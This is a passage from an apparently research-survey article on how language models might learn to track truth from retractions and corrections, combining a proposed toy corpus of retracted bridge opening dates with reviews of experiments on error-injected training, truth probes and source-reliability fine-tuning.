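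Varying r gives another comparison. If the network tracks the truth, the gap between its predicted chances of a notice after wrong and right claims should be 0.7 − r. This gap shrinks steadily from 0.6 at r = 0.1 to 0.3 at r = 0.4 and disappears at r = 0.7, with no jump at r = 0.175, above which most retractions are wrong. An abrupt change in the network's answers at 0.175 would suggest that it has no access to the facts but has learned how reliable the notices are. Such a network should say that a retracted claim is wrong when r is below 0.175 and right when r is above it.

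That change appears only in yes/no answers. With fifty possible years, a notice leaves 49 alternatives and no way to choose among them. At r = 0.1, a retracted claim still has a 36% chance of being right, while each alternative has a chance of about 1.3%. The claimed year is therefore still the best single guess for someone who has only the claim and the notice. When the question asks for the year, the crossing point falls from 17.5% to about 0.4%, so an experimenter who asked only for the year would see no change at 17.5%, the predicted crossing point for yes/no questions.

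Replacing the notice with an arbitrary token, such as an invented word, matters most for a model already trained on English. Such a model has learned what usually follows "this was wrong" in ordinary text, and it may make the same predictions in the toy corpus. With an invented word, it has to learn what follows the notice from the corpus alone. For a network trained from scratch, every word is arbitrary at first, so replacing the notice throughout the corpus should make no difference. If it does, the program that generates the corpus probably has an error.

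### Corrections that follow one false rule

To test for the archivist's opinions, the experimenter gives him a consistent mistake. Say a quarter of the bridges are iron, and he dates every iron bridge three years too late. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) uses a similar design in arithmetic. Each of its invented operators has a true version and a false one. Both add a fixed constant to x + y, so the false version is as simple as the true one. Simulated authors who are truthful about an operator use the true version more than 80% of the time, and untruthful ones use it less than 20% of the time.

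Here the archivist must issue corrections, because bare retractions would rarely reveal his rule. A wrong claim about an iron bridge matches his mistaken date only by chance, in 1 claim in 245, so the network would mostly learn that claims about iron bridges tend to be retracted. A correction such as "it opened in 1934" shows the rule directly.

A network can predict these corrections well for held-out towns without treating them as true. After a correct claim of 1931, the best prediction of what the archivist will write is 1934, even for a network that has learned the true date. The survey entry tests whether the network treats the correction as true. If it also gives 1934 there, it is treating the date from the archivist's rule as the true one.

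The experimenter can make this test harder by leaving iron bridges out of the survey. The corpus then contains two regular ways to calculate an opening year from an anniversary. Subtracting 50 matches the survey's dates for stone bridges, while subtracting 47 matches the archivist's dates for iron ones. The original claims, 80% of which are right, still favour 50. If the network subtracts 47 for iron bridges, it has learned a perfectly consistent but false rule.

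### Retractions of retractions

A wrong retraction may be retracted too, and such chains separate the explanations further. Suppose a county clerk reviews the archivist's notices and withdraws 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. At r = 0.1, the archivist issues 22 notices per 100 claims, of which 8 are wrong. The clerk withdraws 5.6 of the 8 wrong notices and 1.4 of the 14 right ones, or 7 in total.

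After a withdrawal, the original claim is right in 5.6 cases out of 7, or 80%. The chance returns to exactly what it was before the retraction because the clerk is as good at spotting wrong notices as the archivist is at spotting wrong claims. A third official with the same error rates who reversed the clerk's decision would lower it to 36% again, and a fourth who reversed the third's would restore it to 80%.

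An ideal predictor with no other evidence would therefore reverse its answer at every step, just like a network that always follows the last statement. Alternating answers prove little unless the network is also given the anniversary. A network that uses the anniversary should give the same survey entry however long the chain is. The anniversary should also affect the probability it gives to a withdrawal. Once a notice has appeared, the clerk withdraws it with probability 0.7 if the claim was right and 0.1 if it was wrong. A network that can't distinguish the two cases should give 0.32 in both.

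Longer chains can also reveal whether a network has learned a cruder habit of treating every denial as further evidence against the year in the claim, so that two denials count against that year more than one does. If the training chains have at most two notices, chains of three and four are a good test because the network can't have memorised how they end.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) built a different kind of chain into its training data. Its program wrote solutions to maths problems and, with a set probability, inserted a wrong step followed by a token meaning "go back". The next attempt could also be wrong and followed by another "go back". If that probability is 0.5, a quarter of the steps begin with at least two wrong attempts. But every retraction is right and the last attempt is always correct, so a model that keeps the last version would succeed every time.

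### Controls

Several simpler explanations could still produce a pattern that resembles truth-tracking. The following controls address them:

- The true year and a false one should appear equally often with each disputed town's name. The program can even out the numbers with questions, which mention a year without asserting it: "A visitor asked whether the bridge at Orlen opened in 1934." Even a modest imbalance matters. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, where the false answers followed one rule, models preferred them in 72% of pairs when they made up 60% of the examples, and in 90% when they made up 80%.

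- Documents should appear in a new random order on every pass through the corpus, so that the anniversary comes before the notice about as often as after it. For some towns, the program can put the claim and the notice in separate documents. The network will then sometimes encounter the notice first, and a preference for recent text will no longer look like acceptance of retractions.

- All answers should contain the same number of tokens, because shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. The false answers in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* were on average 0.58 tokens shorter than the right ones. This helped push the right answer's share of the probability as low as 43.5%, where 50% means no preference. Among answers of equal length, the lowest figure was 46.7%.

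- There should be many possible years. With only two, a retraction of 1931 would reveal 1934, and a network could find the true answer just by reversing a wrong claim. The experimenter must then add up the probabilities of all 49 wrong years when scoring, since otherwise the right year can appear to win merely because the wrong ones divide the rest between them.

- Some claims should never attract a retraction. The archivist doesn't work outside the county, so the network should expect no notice there, even after a claim that the anniversary contradicts. A network that expects one anyway has merged "false" with "likely to be retracted". *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) included a similar comparison group, with 1,000 invented people whose biographies conflict and 1,000 whose biographies don't. It also trained a model on a twin corpus without the conflicting versions. The equivalent here is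 a twin corpus without any notices.

- Another twin corpus should contain the same number of notices, placed at random, so that the archivist retracts 22% of right and wrong claims alike. The survey and the claims already reward a network for knowing the dates. Only an improvement over this corpus can be credited to the retractions.

- For the undocumented towns, nothing in the corpus reveals the true year when the claim is wrong. A network that finds it more often than one time in 49 must be using an accidental clue, such as a difference in wording.

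An experiment that finds no preference for truth also needs a control. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov trained models on a corpus with no false rule and measured how much probability they gave the right answer compared with possible errors. The largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the right answer 99.7%, but the smallest, with 3.5 million, gave it only 64.1%, so a weak preference for true answers could go unnoticed in a network of that size.

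Before adding any wrong retractions, the experimenter should also train a network with r = 0, where every notice is right. If that network's predicted chance of a notice still doesn't depend on the facts, it has the same problem as the one trained by Hase and colleagues, and the harder tests will be uninformative. Training must continue well after the network has memorised the dates. The toy networks of Ravfogel and colleagues memorised their facts within about 1,000 training batches but began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500.

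### What a positive result would leave open

A network could pass every test by giving the true year in survey entries after wrong retractions, through long chains and against a consistent false rule. It might still, like Andreas's network, have learned only to imitate its authors, here a surveyor who is always right and an archivist who is sometimes wrong. The survey entries would show that the network can recover the truth and use it in the right entries, but not that it would favor the truth in a document whose author is unknown.

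Natural text also contains falsehoods that sound more plausible than the facts, whereas a random false year never sounds more plausible than the true one. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models can tell what is true from what sounds true by giving them examples that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then asking about surprising truths and common misconceptions. This ability rose and fell during pretraining instead of improving steadily. A network could do perfectly on the bridges and still mistake plausible falsehoods for facts.

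Ravfogel and colleagues list further differences between their toy world and real text, and most of them apply here. Real facts involve many kinds of relation and constrain one another. If a town is in a county and the county is in a country, the town is in that country, which rules out many false claims at once. In this corpus, the only other fact that constrains a bridge's date is its anniversary. Real text could therefore make truth-tracking easier in some ways and harder in others, and the toy result wouldn't show which effect is larger.

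*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) put 59 questions to five existing models, each with one answer in the original text and another in its official correction. In 57% of cases the models gave neither answer. When they did give one of the two, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time. This shows that a correction can be published without reliably changing what models answer. It doesn't show that the models failed to learn from a correction they had read, because they may have seen the original text far more often.

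This design still does not test facts that nobody in the corpus knows. Whoever organised Orlen's anniversary knew when the bridge opened, and so did the surveyor. In a harder version, one document could say that Orlen's bridge opened in the same year as the mill at Tarn, and another could give the mill's anniversary. The network would then have to combine the two documents to answer correctly. But the survey has always been right in training, so the network could still be predicting what a well-informed surveyor would write. If the surveyor has some mistaken beliefs, a good predictor of the survey will reproduce them, even when the rest of the corpus contains enough evidence to work out the truth.

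## Small models trained on mistakes followed by correct corrections

To check a claim about a bridge in the proposed corpus, a network has to recall an anniversary from another document. *Physics of Language Models* gave small models an easier version of this task, in which the text in front of the model contains everything it needs. The paper also introduced training on mistakes that are corrected as soon as they occur, a method researchers have since tried on database queries, Sudoku and logic puzzles.

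### Maths problems with inserted mistakes

A program generates each problem and its solution. The problem gives numbers for some quantities, defines others in terms of one another, and asks for one of them. The solution calculates one quantity per sentence, and each quantity must come after all those it depends on. Arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts), so the numbers stay small and the difficulty is finding a valid order for the calculations.

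The most common mistake models make on these problems is to start on a quantity too early. The wrong steps that the program inserts before its "go back" tokens are therefore false starts of this kind, in which it names a quantity that isn't ready. In a simplified version of the paper's example, there are 17 daypacks and 13 backpacks, and the number of studios is their sum:

> Define daypacks as p; so p = 17.
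>
> Define studios as *(go back)*
>
> Define backpacks as W; so W = 13.
>
> Define studios as B; so B = p + W = 17 + 13 = 7.

The second line amounts to a claim that the number of studios can already be calculated, and the "go back" token retracts that claim. At a rate of 0.5, half of all attempts are false starts.

The researchers trained 12-layer models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch. They generated new problems throughout training, so the models couldn't do well by memorising which records contained a retraction. They trained one set of models on problems of up to 15 operations and tested it on problems of 20 to 23. They trained another set on problems of up to 21 operations and tested it on problems of 28 to 32. A solution counted as right only if every step was right. All the models in a set trained on the same number of tokens, about 39 billion for the easier set, so a model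 whose data included mistakes and their corrections trained on fewer problems than one with error-free data.

| Rate of false starts in training | Accuracy on 23-operation problems | Accuracy on 32-operation problems | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 85.3% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 78.8% | 86.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 92.1% | 96.2% |
| 0.4 | 90.2% | 89.3% | 96.4% |
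| 0.5 | 94.5% | 93.7% | 97.5% |

The two middle columns are for problems that open with the question. Each figure is the best result from two training runs and two ways of generating text, so every row looks better than a typical run would. Models trained on error-free solutions already scored 99% or more on problems no longer than those in training, so nearly all of the improvement came on longer problems. On those, a model trained on error-free solutions cannot recover once it has named a quantity too early.

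### Why the models make few mistakes

Models trained with false starts at a rate of 0.2 went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems, although a 16-sentence solution in their training data would contain four false starts on average. The training loss included false starts like any other text. The researchers also tried masking them, or leaving their tokens out of the loss, but it made little difference. At a rate of 0.5, average accuracy was 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without.

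The way the researchers generated the solutions explains much of this. At a rate of 0.2, a predictor that matched its corpus exactly would give a false start a 20% probability. But the researchers had the model either take the most probable token at each step or search for a probable sequence, and both methods favour correct starts.

This can work even at a rate of 0.5, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. In the paper's illustration, two quantities are ready and eight are not. Each correct start then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so the most probable start is correct. The models trained at this rate still went back two to four times per problem, though masking reduced that. If all the false starts had named the same quantity, it would have had a probability of 50% and the model would have produced it. The low number of mistakes therefore depends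 on the errors being scattered, and we shouldn't expect it with coherent errors.

The models also learned when to go back, and the problem contains the information they needed. After "Define studios as", a model can look up what the number of studios depends on and check whether the solution has already given both numbers. The "go back" token follows whenever either is missing and never otherwise, so this check removes all uncertainty about the token. That saves h(0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits per attempt at a rate of 0.2 and a full bit at 0.5, compared with 0.21 bits per claim for the archivist.

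The accuracy figures are good evidence that the model learned more than the crudest contradiction pattern, because a model that had learned only how often retractions occur couldn't use the token to recover from its mistakes. Some of the improvement may have come from making fewer mistakes in the first place, since practice at judging which quantities are ready should also help a model avoid them. Even then, the model would have to use the facts of the problem.

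### A probe for mistakes

The researchers also examined models trained only on error-free solutions. After a model wrote "Define studios as", a probe used the model's internal state to predict whether the number of studios could be calculated yet. Across all quantities, the probe was right 99% of the time. The training data contained no retractions, so the probe can't have been detecting an upcoming one. This avoids the confusion between "true" and "not retracted" that can affect truth probes.

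When the model had just made a mistake, however, the probe labelled the quantity "not ready" only about 60% of the time. *Physics of Language Models* takes this as a sign that the model's internal state often reflects the mistake as soon as it has named the quantity. In the other roughly 40% of cases, the probe found no sign of the mistake. A model tends to make mistakes on harder cases, and the probe's average accuracy over all quantities is a poor guide to its accuracy on those.

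The researchers then used the probe while the model generated solutions. Whenever the probe flagged a mistake, they returned the model to the end of the previous sentence and let it try again. On one set of 23-operation problems, this raised accuracy from 78% to only about 80%, while pretraining on false starts raised it to 95%. Replacing the probe with a perfect detector helped much more, so even a 1% error rate in detection greatly reduced the gain from retrying.

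### Adding the mistakes only in fine-tuning

Training on mistakes worked much less well when it began only after pretraining. The researchers took models pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on data with false starts at a rate of 0.2. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Average accuracy was 91.8% before fine-tuning and between 85.2% and 92.9% afterwards, depending on the number of additional weights and on masking. Models that had trained on the false starts from the beginning averaged 96.2%.

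Fine-tuning all the weights did work, and average accuracy reached 96.9%. But this second round of training was as long as the first, and the result was no better than that of training on data with false starts in both rounds. The researchers conclude that correcting mistakes is a separate skill from solving problems without making any, and that learning it requires larger changes to the weights than learning to detect mistakes. So if a model fine-tuned with LoRA fails to learn from retractions, the cause may be the fine-tuning method.

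In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for database queries. They continued pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on questions, reasoning steps and finished queries. Before some steps, they inserted a later step followed by a "go back" token. At the best rate of these false starts, the model's queries scored 58.7%, compared with 54.7% after the same training on error-free reasoning. With LoRA, the best score was 50.1%. However, they compared the LoRA models with a model whose weights had all been trained, so the lower score may have had nothing to do with the mistakes.

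Their model was also less confident in the tokens just before a "go back" than in those just after, which they interpret as evidence that it had learned to correct itself. A simpler explanation is that the inserted steps were random, so even a predictor that couldn't recognise a mistake would be less confident in them than in the correct steps that followed.

### Inserted mistakes and a model's own

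A model that learns to retract the mistakes in its training data can still fail to learn to retract its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. They inserted one to four errors into a fifth of the worked solutions, following each error with a statement that it was a mistake and then the correct step. Compared with training on clean solutions, accuracy rose by less than 5% on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by roughly 10% for two of the models and not at all for the third.

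Wu and colleagues then gave the models partial solutions that ended in an error. Some errors were inserted, and others were made naturally by copies of the same models trained only on clean solutions. On Sudoku, one model recognised 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, and sometimes it flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again. The program that inserted the multiplication errors could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural errors, so the inserted errors were not simply of the wrong kind.

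Wu and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between inserted and natural errors and leave the mechanism open. The models may have compared each step with what they would have written themselves. An inserted error usually differs from that, but a natural error is what the model would have written. If so, a model's retractions depend on its own calculations, whether or not those are correct, much as the archivist's depend on his opinions. This might also explain why the probe in *Physics of Language Models* did so much worse on the model's own mistakes.

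More recent results also suggest that predicting a correction and making one are different abilities. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 on verified corrections. The models learned to predict the corrections, but none became better at recovering from a mistake when generating text freely.

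Recovering from a mistake doesn't require recognising it either. When Qiu and Agarwal gave the untrained 8-billion-parameter model a partial solution containing an error, it reached a valid solution in 63% of attempts, and in 88.5% when its prompt also included a worked solution to the same problem. But when they asked models with the worked solution whether a partial solution was correct so far, the models flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones, depending on model size. A model could have used the worked solution to solve the problem again without finding the error.

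Four projects use other sources of mistakes. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) keeps the model's own faulty reasoning word for word and adds a correction at the first error, which should reduce the mismatch Wu and colleagues found. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) inserts a set number of wrong turns into solutions to Sudoku and other puzzles, to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) also uses Sudoku, and gives the model a short reason for each retraction. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses logic problems in ordinary language instead of mathematics, with about 6,000 training examples. All four rely on a solver, an automatic checker or a reference solution to identify the mistakes. This makes good training data, but it means the last statement is also the true one, as in the original maths corpus.

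### When the retracted step was right

*Physics of Language Models* contains some wrong retractions, a side effect of trying to make the data easier to produce. In one version of the data, the program picked false starts from later sentences of the solution without checking whether they were premature. Some of the quantities could already be computed, so the "go back" token sometimes followed a valid start. At a rate of 0.1, average accuracy was 95.5%, slightly higher than with genuine false starts. At 0.5, it fell to 74.6%, far below the 91.8% of models trained on error-free solutions.

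This fall has a likely cause other than the wrong retractions. Near the end of a solution, only one or two later sentences remain, so the errors are no longer scattered, and a single false start can be as probable as the correct one. In a third version, the program picked from all the quantities that the solution had not yet mentioned, some of which were also ready. Accuracy at 0.5 then fell only to 88.9%, which fits this explanation.

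Even when a retraction in this corpus is wrong, the solution later returns to the withdrawn quantity and calculates it correctly, so the model never has to choose between two values. A model that works out the truth and a model that accepts whatever follows a retraction will both end up with the right number.

Making some of the corrections wrong would distinguish a model that tracks truth from one that defers to the last statement. After "B = 17 + 13 = 7", the program could sometimes write a "go back" token and "B = 9", then calculate the rest from the true value, 7. The problem would still give 17 and 13, so the model could check the correction. A truth-tracking model would use 7 in the next step, while a deferring model would use 9.

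## Small models that learn to detect whether a passage is true

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small networks that learned to check statements against facts memorised from other documents, because doing so lowered their loss. The models in the maths experiments did not have to do this. The training corpus contains no retractions, but tracking truth requires the same ability, because a network that can't recognise false claims can't distinguish correct retractions from incorrect ones.

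### Documents that are true or random throughout

Every document has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. If the subjects were bridges and the attributes were their opening years, a document might be "Orlen 1931 Velm 1908". With probability ρ, the program gives both subjects their correct attributes. Otherwise it picks both attributes at random, which might produce "Orlen 1947 Velm 1922". Nothing in the wording shows which kind of document it is, so a network can tell only by knowing when the bridge at Orlen opened.

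The design builds in the clustering of true and false statements that Ravfogel and colleagues call the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*, so the first year helps to predict the second. Suppose a network has memorised every fact but ignores the first pair, and let A be the number of possible attributes. Its best strategy is to give the second subject's correct attribute a probability of about ρ and divide the rest evenly. It then loses −log₂ ρ bits on a true document and log₂ A − log₂(1 − ρ) on a random one. A network that has worked out which kind of document it is processing loses nothing on a true one and log₂ A on a random one. The log₂ A terms cancel, and the average saving is

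−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) = h(ρ),

the binary entropy of the share of true documents. (The formula is exact only as A grows without limit, but with 512 attributes it is very close.) The saving is 1 bit when half of the documents are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. In the second case, most of it comes from the rare random documents, where the loss on the second attribute falls from 15.6 bits to 9. The average of 0.08 bits is less than half of the 0.21 bits per claim that knowing the truth saves in predicting the archivist's retractions.

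### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

As evidence for the hypothesis, Ravfogel and colleagues use the *MAVEN-FACT* dataset (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which labels events in articles as having certainly happened, possibly happened or certainly not happened. Of the 71,274 events with a definite label, 2.09% had not happened. If these events were distributed independently, two events from the same article would both not have happened 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

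However, Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge each event only by the article, so the label marks events that the article itself denies. An accurate report that a company refused to pay would contain such an event, while a confident falsehood would count as a fact. The statistic shows that denials cluster, which would help a model that had learned only a contradiction pattern. It is at best indirect evidence about falsehoods.

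The clustering is also weak. If an article denies one event, the chance that it denies another given event is about 4.3%, compared with 2.1% overall. On these figures, knowing whether one event was denied reduces uncertainty about another's label by less than a thousandth of a bit. A whole article provides more evidence than one event, but the incentive is far stronger in the toy corpus, where the two statements are always of the same kind.

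### How the network compares a statement with its memory

The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse has one attention layer, which averages contributions from the tokens so far, and a normalisation step, which rescales the resulting vector to a fixed length. Suppose 1947 is the correct year for a third town, Dask. After training, the network processes the first pair as follows:

1. The token "Orlen" adds the stored year, 1931, to the average and subtracts "Orlen".
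2. The stated year does the opposite, subtracting itself and adding the town it belongs to. So "1931" subtracts 1931 and adds "Orlen", while "1947" subtracts 1947 and adds "Dask".
3. If the stated year is correct, the contributions cancel. If it is 1947, four terms are left over: plus 1931, minus 1947, minus "Orlen" and plus "Dask".
4. The leftover terms make the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it.

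Let a₁ and a₂ be the strengths of the two town terms and b₁ and b₂ those of the two year terms. The sum of the four terms has a squared length of (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)² when the statement is true, and a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂² when it is false. The squared length is always larger for the false statement, by 2a₁a₂ + 2b₁b₂.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear classifier could separate true pairs from false ones in this network. For example, swapping the years in the true pairs "Orlen 1931" and "Dask 1947" makes two false pairs. Before normalisation, each token adds a fixed amount to the classifier's score. Together, the two true pairs contain the same tokens as the two false ones, so their scores have the same total, and the classifier can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false ones below it. Normalisation solves this by converting a difference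 in length into a difference in direction. For example, the component that marks a token's position is equal in every document before normalisation, but normalisation makes it smaller after a false statement, which a linear classifier can detect.

The same process affects the prediction for Velm. After a true statement, Velm's stored year, 1908, has the highest score. After a false one, normalisation lowers that score, and the leftover 1931 ties with it. The network becomes less confident in 1908, which reduces its loss because the second year in such a document is random.

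When attention was fixed as a plain average, this arrangement developed even if every training document was true, so that detecting falsehoods had never improved the network's predictions. When the network could also learn which tokens to attend to, it learned to ignore the first pair if all the training documents were true, and no truth signal appeared. But making one document in a thousand random was enough to produce the signal eventually, although detecting falsehoods then reduced the prediction loss by only about 0.01 bits per document. Very small improvements in prediction can therefore shape what a network learns, at least when there is little else to learn.

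### Memorising first and checking later

The main experiments trained all of the networks' weights on corpora with 512 subjects and 512 attributes, in which 99% of documents were true. The networks memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches and learned to detect truth after about 7,500. Once they had memorised the facts, they completed more than 99% of true documents correctly. At first they gave the correct attribute just as high a probability in random documents, where it almost never appeared.

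The truth signal emerged abruptly, after the network had processed nearly a million documents, about 9,600 of them random. At roughly the same time, its confidence in the correct attribute fell in random documents. As the theory predicts, a probe could separate true from false only after the normalisation step. It makes sense that this phase came second, because a network cannot compare a statement with a fact it has not yet stored. Raising the share of true documents delayed the second phase further.

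Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. They paired sentences so that both were true or both had a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language. Small networks of a more standard design showed the same two phases. Because each network trained on only one type of fact, the experiment can't show whether a false statement about someone's language would make a network less confident in a statement about someone else's birthplace, as general truth detection would require.

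### Evidence from larger models

Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text, also responds to false context. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete true sentences about the languages people speak, after either two true sentences of the same type or two false ones. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after the false sentences. Some of the difference may come from the true sentences making the correct answer more probable.

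Ravfogel and colleagues then tested whether the model's internal truth signal affects its answers. They took the difference between its average activations on true and false statements, multiplied it by three and added it to the activations at the eleventh layer. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar effect for domain-specific directions, but moving activations along a more general truth direction slightly worsened performance. Ravfogel and colleagues used only one type of fact, so their direction may also have been domain-specific.

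Pythia-6.9B provides a view of training itself, because its developer, EleutherAI, released copies saved along the way. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each copy a series of statements and measured its prediction for the last one after true or false context:

| Training step | Final word predicted correctly | Probe's score for detecting false context (0.5 is chance) | Extra uncertainty after false context (entropy) |
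|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The phases overlap here, perhaps because new facts keep appearing throughout training. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one of several possible routes. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a study of 14 models, Vicidomini (2026) reports that the number of dimensions the truth signal occupies depends on the model's knowledge. That would fit some form of comparison with memory, even if larger models carry it out differently.

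### When the most frequent answer is false

The toy network's corpus contains no denials, so the network can't have detected false statements by learning how contradictions look. But "truth" in this corpus still means the most frequent answer. If many documents copied an almanac that wrongly dated the Orlen bridge to 1934, the network would store 1934, and the true year would produce the mismatch.

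The mechanism also depends on errors being random. After detecting a false statement, a network should lose confidence only if it can't predict what the next false statement will say. If all false documents dated bridges three years late, a network that had detected one such document should predict the next late date with full confidence, and preferring the truth would raise its loss. When errors were random in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters gave correct answers 5 percentage points more probability than frequency alone would predict. When the errors followed a rule and the models could learn to anticipate its use, they gave correct answers 7 points less probability than frequency alone would predict.

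### The earlier persona account

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* proposed an earlier explanation of how models come to represent truth, in 2023, which already allowed for consistent errors. It proposed that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that a model learns to recognise this group, which the paper calls a truthful persona, and continues a text as a member would.

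Its first evidence came from Alpaca, an instruction-following model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Before Alpaca began to write an answer, a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be true. Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers on other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary question-and-answer datasets brought no improvement.

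The researchers acknowledge that a model could exploit superficial patterns in TruthfulQA, since many questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%. The fine-tuning results are therefore weaker evidence for a general truthful persona than they first appear.

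The paper's arithmetic corpus, in which each operator has a true and a false version, gives a more controlled test. In one form of the corpus, some authors were truthful about every operator and others about none. A network trained on this form correctly predicted that a new author who had been truthful about three operators would be truthful about a fourth. In the other form, each author was truthful about a different subset of operators. A network trained on that form predicted that the most truthful new author would get the fourth operator wrong, because the most similar author in the training data had gotten it wrong.

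Probes also showed that the network computed both the true and the false answer before giving the one that the author it was imitating would give. Whichever kind of author that was, a probe could recover the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%, compared with less than 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation.

Each equation in that corpus began with a token naming its author, so the network could learn each author's record directly. Ravfogel and colleagues removed the names and every other outward sign of reliability, and showed that a network can still identify a reliable passage by its agreement with stored facts. In both accounts, though, the network learns to continue a passage as it began, and neither account gives a reason to expect a return to the truth after a falsehood.

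### What a retraction would change

When a document gives the wrong year for Orlen and then corrects it, a true statement follows a false one, which breaks the co-occurrence that the mechanism relies on. Suppose 80% of first statements are true and are always followed by another true statement. If every false statement is followed by another false one, recognising whether the first statement is true saves 0.72 bits on the next attribute. If half of the false statements are followed by a true correction instead, the saving falls to 0.27 bits. If all of them are, it falls to zero, because the second statement is then true whether or not the first one was.

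The network would still benefit from recognising a false claim, because this helps to predict whether a retraction will appear. But it would have to use the information differently. A mismatch in Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus means that the next statement is probably wrong, whereas in a corpus with reliable corrections it means that a notice is likely and that the year in the notice is probably right. A network trained on both kinds of text would need to learn when each rule applies, perhaps from the word "Notice".

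A bare retraction such as "the bridge at Orlen did not open in 1947" is true, but it pairs Orlen with a year that doesn't match the stored one, 1931. A network that only compared towns with years would classify this retraction as false and a wrong retraction of 1931 as true, so it must also account for the word "not". Larger models seem to do this in stages. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, and that a truth signal independent of negation becomes dominant by the middle layers.

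Corrections also mention the same town twice, whereas the toy network's answers tie only when the two towns are different. After "Orlen 1947", the leftover year is 1931. If the next token is "Orlen" again, the network retrieves 1931 again, and the two contributions add together. With all the strengths equal, the idealised network would give 1931 a higher probability after a false claim about Orlen than after a true one. It would therefore predict right corrections well, but it would also keep predicting 1931 when the archivist wrongly corrected a true claim, which would produce a high loss. Ravfogel and colleagues did not train on such sequences, and training on them would change the weights.

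*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, or vice versa, while representations of unrelated facts mostly stay the same. If a retraction in a prompt had this effect, a probe applied afterwards might reflect what the text most recently established, even if the fact stored in the model had not changed.

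## Fine-tuning tests of reliable and unreliable sources

A network that can compare statements with stored facts still has to learn what a retraction notice means, which depends on how often the retractions that come with it are correct. A single notice doesn't show this, so the network has to learn from many documents how reliable the archivist is and apply that to notices about other facts.

Two experiments that first appeared in 2023 tested whether fine-tuning can teach a model how reliable a source has been. Both used ordinary statements instead of retractions.

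### Definitions with random tags

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with an alias, a random string that always stood for the same person. For example, a training question might ask what "xyz" did, and the answer would be "Queen". Separate documents contained definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", meaning that xyz is Cleopatra. Here, "qwerty" is a tag, another random string with no prior meaning.

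In the first stage of training, the model received definitions of aliases, each marked with one of two tags, along with five answered questions about each alias. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might give "abc" as an alias for Socrates when, according to the answers, abc lived in the UK. Because the definitions and the questions were in different documents, the model had to connect them through the alias.

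The second stage contained only definitions, for new aliases and new people. Some had the reliable tag and others had the unreliable one. The researchers then tested the model with questions about the new aliases, counting every definition as correct regardless of its tag. The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, because it contained no questions. The model had learned from the first stage how much to learn from each kind of definition. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning*.

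The paper gives the accuracies only in graphs and describes the differences as "small but significant". The main results are averages over 20 runs, each with new aliases and tags. The gap was wider when the model was asked directly for the name of the person behind an alias. In training, the model predicted the definitions equally well whichever tag they had, so it seems to have memorised both kinds but made less use of one.

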